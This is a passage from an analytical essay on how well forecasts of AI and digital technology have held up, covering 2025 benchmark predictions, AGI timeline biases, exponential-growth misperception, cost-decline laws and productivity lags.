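On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that as many as 10,000 AI agents worked on it, using computation worth many millions of dollars. A proof of another of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November. This conjecture, made in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Brune and van Erven (2026), in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, list both problems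 among those that mathematicians have resolved with substantial help from AI.

The researchers' median was therefore about 28 years too late, though they may still have given an early solution some chance. Someone who gives an event a 50% chance within 30 years, and the same chance every year, gives it about a 4% chance in the first 21 months. Other forecasts were similar. Wladawsky-Berger reports that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 20% chance that AI would substantially help solve a highly complex mathematical problem by 2030, or about 4% a year. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports that the same panel's median was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the seven problems by 2040. Todd's own estimate was 7% by December 2027.

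The doubters reasonably argued that success at Olympiad problems need not lead to success at the seven. Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, but a mathematician can spend a whole career on one of the seven without solving it. Todd also expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and real discoveries. In July 2025 the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few to predict rapid success, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

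Simon and Newell had made almost the same forecast in 1957, predicting that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years. Experts have therefore forecast nearly the same achievement both decades too early and decades too late.

### The one-year forecasts for 2025

Forecasts over a single year have been more accurate. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey of 421 people, taken between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, on how far AI would progress by the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results.

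| Measure | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
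| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The respondents were an unusual group, as most came through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Their forecasts were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench. Some expected companies to avoid reporting high Cybench scores because the results would look dangerous.

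The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly exact, partly by luck. OpenAI announced its model o3 while the survey was open. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that o3 scored 24%, so the typical forecast for the end of 2025 made before the announcement was already out of date by the end of 2024. According to Epoch AI, those earlier forecasts were about 30 percentage points too low and later ones about 10 too high, and the errors offset each other in the combined median.

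Respondents could also give ranges that they were 80% sure of. These ranges contained the true result 70 to 87% of the time for the five tests, close to the 80% target, but only 58% of the time for revenue. Epoch AI calculates that the three companies' revenue rate grew about 4.8-fold during the year, while many respondents expected it to double or triple. The starting revenue figure they saw was several months old, but Epoch AI finds that this explains only part of the error.

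Most forecasters were right not to expect AI to have large effects on output or employment in the wider economy by now. Todd agrees that it has not had them. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, while some company leaders predicted a rise in overall unemployment of at least 10 to 20%. The small effects so far fit the experts' view better, though 2030 is some years away.

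### Why the errors go both ways

The failed forecasts about cars and radiologists were about real-world use, while the recent forecasts that were too slow were mostly about tests. Test scores rise as soon as a developer finishes a better model, but adoption takes longer. Epoch AI quotes the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, who says that models become impressive as fast as people who expect AGI soon predict, but useful only as fast as people who expect it later predict.

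Revenue does not fit this explanation, because it measures what customers pay for and still grew faster than almost anyone predicted. The founders' forecasts do not fit either, because they were about what machines could do and predicted it decades too early.

The founders of AI had almost no data to extrapolate from. A forecaster in 2025 could look at several years of test scores, while Simon had a few small programs and no way to tell how much harder the remaining problems were. Armstrong and Sotala argue that people predict progress fairly well when it mainly takes effort and money, but badly when it needs a new idea. They use the Riemann hypothesis as an example of the second kind, asking how anyone could estimate when it would be solved.

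Accuracy also depends on how far ahead the forecast is. Forecasts for one year ahead were wrong by up to 20 percentage points on the tests, while forecasts for 20 or 30 years ahead have missed by decades. But short-range forecasts can still fail. Musk was wrong about robotaxis one year ahead, and also wrong that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The second prediction is one of five that the AI Forecast Ledger had settled by September 2026. Four of the five were wrong, and the only correct one was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet on Olympiad gold by 2025.

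The choice of forecasts has a lot to do with that poor record. AI Forecast Ledger collects the most publicized predictions, and bold claims attract more attention than cautious ones. It also counts a forecast that comes true a few months late as a miss, just as it does one that never comes true. Todd measured the delay instead, and so judged company leaders to be only slightly too optimistic.

Dates for AGI are open to an even stronger bias, because until people agree that AGI exists, a forecast can be shown wrong only if it was too early. A prediction of AGI by 1985 has already failed, but nobody can yet show that a prediction of 2100 is too late. All 15 failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's data therefore had to be too early, whether forecasters generally predict AGI too early or too late.

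Tests have the opposite bias. Researchers write a new test when AI has little left to gain on the old one, or when it scores badly on the same kind of question in a new form, so a new test usually leaves plenty of room for improvement. Developers then work to raise their scores on it. A set of forecasting questions about current tests will therefore include more cases of fast progress than a set about surgery or plumbing.

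People also change which AI achievements they count as important. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that 20 years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that it was time to worry if AI solved one of the Clay Institute's problems. He objects to people who respond to each achievement by naming another that AI hasn't managed yet. A forecaster who does this never has to admit a mistake, which is a good reason to write milestones down in advance.

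Revisions to forecasts provide evidence that does not depend on which milestones are chosen. A forecaster who expects to move her date earlier next year should move it now, so over time her revisions should go in both directions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI over the past five years. This suggests that the older forecasts were too slow, although one large surprise, such as ChatGPT, can move all three kinds of forecast at once.

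### From short-range accuracy to long-range forecasts

There is little evidence that the people who have forecast AI best over a year or two also give more accurate dates for AGI. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their beliefs about the risk of human extinction or other catastrophes by 2100. The comparison was with beliefs about risk rather than dates for AGI, and only some of the questions were about AI.

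Epoch AI's review found that respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later predicted the 2025 test results about equally well. The second group scored slightly higher, but the difference could easily be chance. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that respondents as a whole were about right on the tests and had a median date of 2030 for HLMI. Their accuracy is not strong support for the 2030 date, because people with much later dates predicted the results just as well.

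A year of test scores may provide no evidence about the beliefs behind long-range forecasts. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose AGI forecasts differ by many years, largely because they disagree about what high scores mean for real work. If two forecasters both give a result a 60% chance, seeing it happen doesn't help show which of them is right.

Short-range results do matter when a long-range forecast depends on them. AI's mathematical discoveries undermine a forecast of AGI after 2050 if the forecaster chose that date because she thought AI would not make such discoveries sooner, but not if she chose it because robots learn slowly.

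Sarma and colleagues point out that too few of the field's forecasts have been settled to tell whose probabilities to trust. The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament will be settled in 2030. In one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts, who gave it nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09 (0.99 ÷ 0.91), because both groups thought he was very unlikely to affirm it.

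## Why have digital technologies often arrived sooner than expected?

Smartphones and cloud computing grew faster than many experts foresaw, and forecasters who underestimated AI's recent test scores may have repeated the same mistake. Studies of old forecasts have found that predictions about digital technology came true more often than predictions about other things. This doesn't show that digital technology usually arrives sooner than expected, as some people conclude from cases like smartphones.

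### How old forecasts turned out

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts grade each forecast from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). About 45% got an average grade of 2 or better, which Albright counted as accurate. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) argues that Kahn and Wiener had expected 90 to 95% to come true.

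They did much better on computing and communications. Albright reports that about 80% of their forecasts in that field were right, compared with half or fewer in each of the other eight fields. The experts gave some of their best grades to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and widespread use of computers in business, and some of their worst to those of human hibernation and nuclear explosives for mining.

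This does not show that Kahn and Wiener underestimated how fast computing would advance. The experts judged only whether something had happened by 2000, so a technology that businesses adopted in 1980 counted the same as one they adopted in 1999. Kahn and Wiener may have predicted equally fast progress in every field, and computing may have been the only one that advanced that fast.

In *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), the economist John Kay writes that someone who extended the trends of 1966 would have expected far more progress in materials, transport and medicines than occurred. Electronics was the only area where this method would have predicted too little. This directly supports the popular view that digital technologies arrived sooner than expected, though it is one writer's judgement rather than a measurement.

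*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports a gap like Albright's. Kott and Perconti collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020, and ten senior US Army scientists graded them from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). Forecasts about sensors, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Chance alone would produce such a gap between 0.4% and 3.5% of the time, depending on which grades count as correct. But the scientists gave full marks to anything available in 2020 or earlier, so this study can't show early arrival either. Kott and Perconti also left out technologies that appeared without anyone having forecast them, which they consider a serious limitation.

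*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared the dates forecast for technologies with the dates they arrived. It counted a forecast as successful if the error was at most 30% of the time forecast, so an event forecast for ten years ahead could come after seven to 13 years. According to Kott and Perconti, 38 to 39% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead met this standard, but only 14% of longer ones did. Overall, technologies were as likely to arrive earlier than forecast as later, though computers may still have tended to come early. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but Fye and colleagues could not explain why from their data.

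The technologies that forecasters left out are better evidence of surprise. Between 2001 and 2005, MIT's magazine *Technology Review* chose 40 technologies that it expected to profoundly affect the economy. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, found that only four of them had yearly sales above $10 billion about a decade later. He also found eight technologies, all digital, that had passed $10 billion by 2015 but had never been on the magazine's lists, including smartphones ($400 billion), cloud computing ($175 billion) and tablet computers ($60 billion).

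Forecasters in other fields also miss breakthroughs. In 2001 a panel of medical experts predicted breakthroughs in Alzheimer's disease and heart disease over the next 20 years. *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations* (Shekelle and Goldman, 2018) reports that 15 of the 17 predictions were close to correct or at least pointed in the right direction, but that the panel missed three breakthroughs.

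The retrospective studies therefore show that people forecast digital technology more accurately, but they don't show that it arrived sooner than expected. The evidence that it did comes from Kay's comparison, Funk's list and the AI test results since 2022. That evidence supports saying that digital technologies have often arrived sooner than expected, but not that they usually do.

### Misjudging exponential growth

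Digital technologies have often arrived sooner than expected partly because people underestimate exponential growth. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked volunteers to continue series of numbers that grew exponentially, such as figures for pollution. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of participants guessed less than half the right answer, and two-thirds guessed less than a tenth of it.

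Later experiments found the same bias. In March 2020, Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, told Swiss university students that 974 people had caught a disease and that the number grew by 26% a day. The students had to guess the number after 30 days without a calculator. The answer is

974 × 1.26³⁰ ≈ 1,000,000

If the disease had instead added the same number of cases every day, 26% of the original 974, there would have been

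974 × (1 + 30 × 0.26) ≈ 8,600

The median guess was 15,000, much closer to the second figure than to the first. Other students learned that the number doubled every three days, which describes the same growth. Their median guess was 256,000, still only about a quarter of the right answer.

Most of the students knew that people make this mistake. Of those given the growth rate, 83% thought the others would guess too low, yet 90% guessed too low themselves. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* concludes that awareness of the bias does not prevent it. The size of the error depends on how fast the quantity grows. At 9% a day, the right answer was about 13,000, and the median guess was 5,000. Students told that the number doubled every eight days guessed 15,000, slightly too high.

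People can even misjudge growth that has already happened. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked Americans to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their estimates rose in nearly a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so participants underestimated the growth by 46%. In another experiment, participants forecast the number of cases 15 days ahead. Those who first made a guess for every third day gave final estimates 173% higher than those who forecast only the final number.

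People can also find the same change easier to judge when it is expressed as a decline. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people made much smaller errors with falling series than with rising ones. A reader may therefore get a better sense of AI's progress from the falling price of a task than from the rising amount of computation a dollar buys.

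These experiments explain less about professionals, who can use a calculator. Professionals find it hard to judge whether a trend will continue, whereas the students were told that it would. But the scale of a measurement can mislead experts too. Todd writes that his forecasts were too low partly because he had not fully appreciated that, on a steady exponential trend, going from 2% to 4% on a test is as large a step as from 10% to 20%.

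### One quantity, two forecasts

Suppose a technology has reached 1% of the performance it needs and its performance doubles every year. A linear forecaster expects each year to add as much as the last, while an exponential forecaster expects the doubling to continue.

| Year | Level reached | Gain in the past year | Linear forecast of the time left | Exponential forecast of the time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
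| 0 | 1% | 0.5 points | 198 years | 6.6 years |
| 2 | 4% | 2 points | 48 years | 4.6 years |
| 4 | 16% | 8 points | 10.5 years | 2.6 years |
| 6 | 64% | 32 points | 1.1 years | 0.6 years |

Within six years, the linear forecaster's estimate of the time remaining falls from two centuries to about one year. Progress seems to her to have suddenly sped up, although the growth rate never changed. Most of the visible progress comes at the end. Less than three years before the technology reaches its goal, it is still only 16% of the way there.

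A forecaster who assumes exponential growth can also be badly wrong. Many technologies follow an S-curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off. If a technology will level off at 10% of its target performance, the usual formula for an S-curve implies that its growth rate at 1% of the target is only a tenth lower than it was at the start. A forecaster could easily mistake that drop for noise.

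### Costs that keep falling

Exponential trends surprise people only if they last, and many trends in technology have lasted for decades. Bill Gates once said that exponential improvement is rare and that information technology has spoiled and confused people about it. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested this idea on 62 technologies, from computer memory to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. Costs fell roughly exponentially for many of them, though much faster for information technology than for beer or gas pipelines.

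They compared several formulas, of which two are well known. A general version of Moore's law makes cost depend on time:

C = B × e^(−mt)

Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, makes it depend on how much manufacturers have produced so far:

C = B × x^(−w)

Here C is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, t is time, x is the total number of units produced to date, and B, m and w are constants. Nagy and colleagues fitted each formula to data from before a past date and checked its forecast against later data. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law only slightly behind.

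The two formulas perform so similarly because production usually grows exponentially too. If x grows at a rate g, both formulas predict the same fall in cost when w equals m ÷ g. This also suggests that digital products get cheaper so quickly because their production grows quickly. Suppose each doubling of total production cuts a product's cost by 20%. Halving the cost then takes about 3.1 doublings, which is about three years if total production doubles every year, but 31 years if it doubles every ten.

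Under Moore's law, costs keep falling even if production stops growing, but under Wright's law they then fall more and more slowly. Nagy and colleagues had few examples of shrinking production, so their data provide little evidence of how long costs would keep falling in an industry that investors had abandoned.

Even a reliable trend gives an imprecise forecast for the distant future. Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to project that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they projected 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The top of the range was 4 times the bottom for 2020 and more than 27 times the bottom for 2030.

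Digital technologies can arrive sooner than expected when forecasters follow scientific research and overlook the falling cost of components. Funk thinks the editors of *Technology Review* relied on university scientists and so picked research fields such as synthetic biology and T-rays. The technologies they missed needed no new science and became affordable because processors, memory, displays and internet connections had been improving for decades. Funk puts the yearly improvement in such components at 30 to 40%, which multiplies performance by between 14 and 29 in ten years. A smartphone needs good versions of several components at once, so it can go from impractical to practical within a few years even if none of its parts improves suddenly.

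Albright, by contrast, suggests that the same trends made the 1967 forecasts about computing accurate, because the fall in costs was already visible. A technology that follows a steady trend arrives sooner than expected only for people who ignore the trend.

### Copying, networks and short design cycles

Software is easier to copy, distribute and correct than a car or a medicine. The developer pays once to write it, and each additional copy costs almost nothing. Customers receive it over the internet on devices they already own, and the developer can correct a fault in millions of copies within days. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype* lists such existing networks among the reasons AI can reach millions of users without extensive physical installation.

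ChatGPT shows how quickly a digital technology can spread. It opened in November 2022 and had 100 million weekly users in 2023. By October 2025 it had more than 800 million, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). If it had kept adding 100 million a year, it would have had just under 300 million by then. Instead the number doubled three times in about two years, or once every eight months. That pace could not last, because ten times as many users would have been nearly everyone alive.

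Short design cycles also speed progress, because developers learn from each version. If each version of a product is 20% better than the last, a team that releases one version a year improves its product 38-fold in 20 years, while a team that needs five years per version improves it only about twofold. According to Kott and Perconti, a major American defence programme takes around two decades to get from a concept to a first working system, often after ten years or more of basic research. OpenAI, by contrast, released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and outsiders were testing its successor by November.

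Success then attracts more effort. Albright describes a loop in which falling costs make it cheaper to experiment, so more people contribute ideas and costs fall further. Investors strengthen the loop by paying for the next generation before the current one has reached its limits. *The real cost of sequencing* explains that Moore's law is a series of S-curves. Each manufacturing method improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off, and a newer method takes over.

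A technology trend continues only if someone pays for each new method. *The real cost of sequencing* cites a rule that the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years, which makes a factory 32 times as expensive after 20 years. Chipmakers could afford this because their sales grew too. If sales stopped growing, nobody would pay for the next method and the trend would end, even if physics allowed another step.

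AI models share only some of software's advantages. A developer can copy a finished model in minutes, but each answer uses chips and electricity, so serving twice as many people takes roughly twice as much computation. Running costs therefore matter more for AI than they did for ordinary software.

### How fast AI is getting cheaper

That price has fallen much faster than the cost of most technologies. Besides the study that found a 13-fold yearly fall in the price of a given test score, Genewein and colleagues cite one that found a five- to tenfold yearly fall. A task that costs $1,000 today would cost $8 after three more years at the slowest of these rates, or 46 cents at the fastest.

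The Centre for Future Generations cites OpenAI's Dane Vahey, who reported a steeper fall in the price of AI, of 99% in 18 months. Solar power took almost 40 years to become that much cheaper. Vahey's figure deserves some caution because OpenAI sells AI, but even if the price fell fivefold each year, AI would become 100 times cheaper in less than three years.

This makes it easy to dismiss a use of AI too early. A manager who finds that a task costs 100 times too much to do with AI may reasonably consider it unrealistic. At the rates in the two studies, the same task becomes affordable in 1.8 to 2.9 years, about as long as a large company takes to plan and carry out a big software project.

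Genewein and colleagues attribute part of this decline to price competition. That part cannot be repeated, because sellers can give up their profit margins only once. For the underlying cost of computation, they more cautiously assume a fourfold fall each year, which would make a 100-fold reduction take 3.3 years.

The studies also measure the price of abilities that AI already has. New abilities often start out expensive, so customers who always want the best model may not see their bills fall at all. Genewein and colleagues give the example of computer security, where attackers and defenders may both respond to cheaper AI by using far more of it.

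### Digital products that came late

Many digital technologies have disappointed. The Centre for Future Generations names virtual reality, blockchain (a way of keeping shared records that no single company controls) and the metaverse (a proposed network of virtual worlds). All three attracted enormous investment but fell short of predictions. Self-driving cars came years after the dates that Brin and Musk gave. Cheap components also cannot create demand. Kay mentions automated grocery stores, which were technically feasible by 1998 but which customers did not want.

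*Technology Review* also picked digital technologies whose markets stayed small for years. Airborne networks and cell-phone viruses, both picked in 2005, each had markets of less than $100 million about ten years later. Natural language processing, the use of computers to handle human language, was picked in 2001 and by Funk's figures still had a market of $1 billion to $5 billion around 2015. Now, 25 years after the magazine chose it, language models have made it one of the most valuable technologies in the world.

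People remember successes better than failures, which makes digital technology look more surprising than it was. Suppose experts consider 100 new digital products and give each a 10% chance of becoming huge. If ten do, the experts' estimates were accurate, but people will mostly remember the ten successes that experts had called unlikely. Funk's list of missed technologies has this problem. It includes only products that had sold more than $10 billion, so it leaves out the failures and cannot show how often digital technologies beat expectations.

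### Invention and productivity

A technology can also arrive on time and still take decades to make the economy more productive. Intel sold the first commercial microprocessor in 1971, and computers were common in American offices by the 1980s. Yet output per hour in the United States grew by only about 1.5% a year between 1973 and 1995, roughly half the rate of the previous 25 years. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Growth rose to around 3% a year between 1995 and 2004, starting about 25 years after the microprocessor appeared.

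Part of the explanation is that companies have to reorganise before they benefit, as Narayanan and Kapoor say of electricity. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson added that the statistics can make productivity look worse during this period. Suppose a company of 100 people moves ten of them from serving customers to redesigning its work around a new computer system. Its sales fall by about 10% while its wage bill stays the same, so measured productivity falls too. The company has gained a better way of working, but official statistics largely leave this out. Productivity rises only once the new system is running and the ten people go back to serving customers.

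A technology can arrive early and still affect the economy late. A forecaster in 1975 would have been right to expect cheap, common computers by 1990, but wrong to expect a productivity boom by then. AI may follow the same pattern, with test scores and revenue exceeding forecasts while national economic statistics barely change. The delay could be shorter this time if AI helps companies adopt it, but rapid progress on tests does not guarantee an equally rapid effect on the economy.

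### Steps that software cannot hurry

Some processes take a fixed amount of time. A trial that measures how many patients survive for five years lasts at least five years, however quickly a computer designed the drug. Concrete has to set, and a new crop variety needs a growing season for each test.

The slowest of these steps soon determines when a technology arrives, just as the work that agents cannot do limits how much they speed up AI research. Better software can sometimes remove a step, for example by replacing a series of crash tests with a simulation, but only if the simulation is accurate enough for engineers and regulators to trust it.

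Physical work is probably one reason for the gap that Kott and Perconti found. Their scientists gave forecasts about weapons that strike visible targets, such as high-power lasers and electromagnetic guns, an average score of only 0.50, compared with 0.95 for forecasts about sensors. Kott and Perconti call the reasons for the gap "far from obvious" and suggest that differences in the maturity of the technologies may also have contributed.

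AI also depends on physical infrastructure. A developer can improve a program overnight but may wait years for a power station or grid connection. Digital technology has spread fastest when the equipment was already in place, and developers of the largest AI models are now installing equipment about as fast as suppliers can build it.

### When the pattern should carry over to AI

AI is most likely to arrive sooner than expected in work that is entirely digital. Developers can try many versions quickly and cheaply when a program can check the results, and a successful version can spread within weeks when customers receive it over a network. Software engineering, mathematics and much of AI research meet these conditions, and they are where AI has recently exceeded forecasts the most. Nursing and plumbing do not meet them, because somebody has to build each robot, and a mistake can injure a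 person or flood a house.

Whether to move a forecast earlier also depends on how the forecaster reached the date. The experiments on exponential growth are a reason to distrust dates that people produce by intuition, including many survey answers. But someone who extends METR's doubling time has already assumed exponential growth, so moving their date earlier would correct for the same mistake twice. Todd says he had corrected his own errors by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate. As more forecasters do the same, digital technology should surprise them less often.

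In the example of a technology at 1% of its goal, the forecaster also knows where the goal is. Nobody knows this for AGI, but if progress is exponential, even a large error about the distance causes a fairly small error about the date. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, developers will reach 100 times what they have now in two years and a million times in six. A forecaster could therefore misjudge the compute AGI requires by a factor of 10,000 and be wrong about the date by only four years.

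That calculation assumes that effective compute will keep growing at this pace and that more of it is enough to reach AGI. The first assumption is doubtful beyond about 2030, if only because of the growth in spending it would require. The second fails if AGI needs an idea nobody has had yet, such as a good way for models to keep learning after training. Cheaper computation would let researchers test more candidate ideas, but they cannot predict from price trends when one will work.
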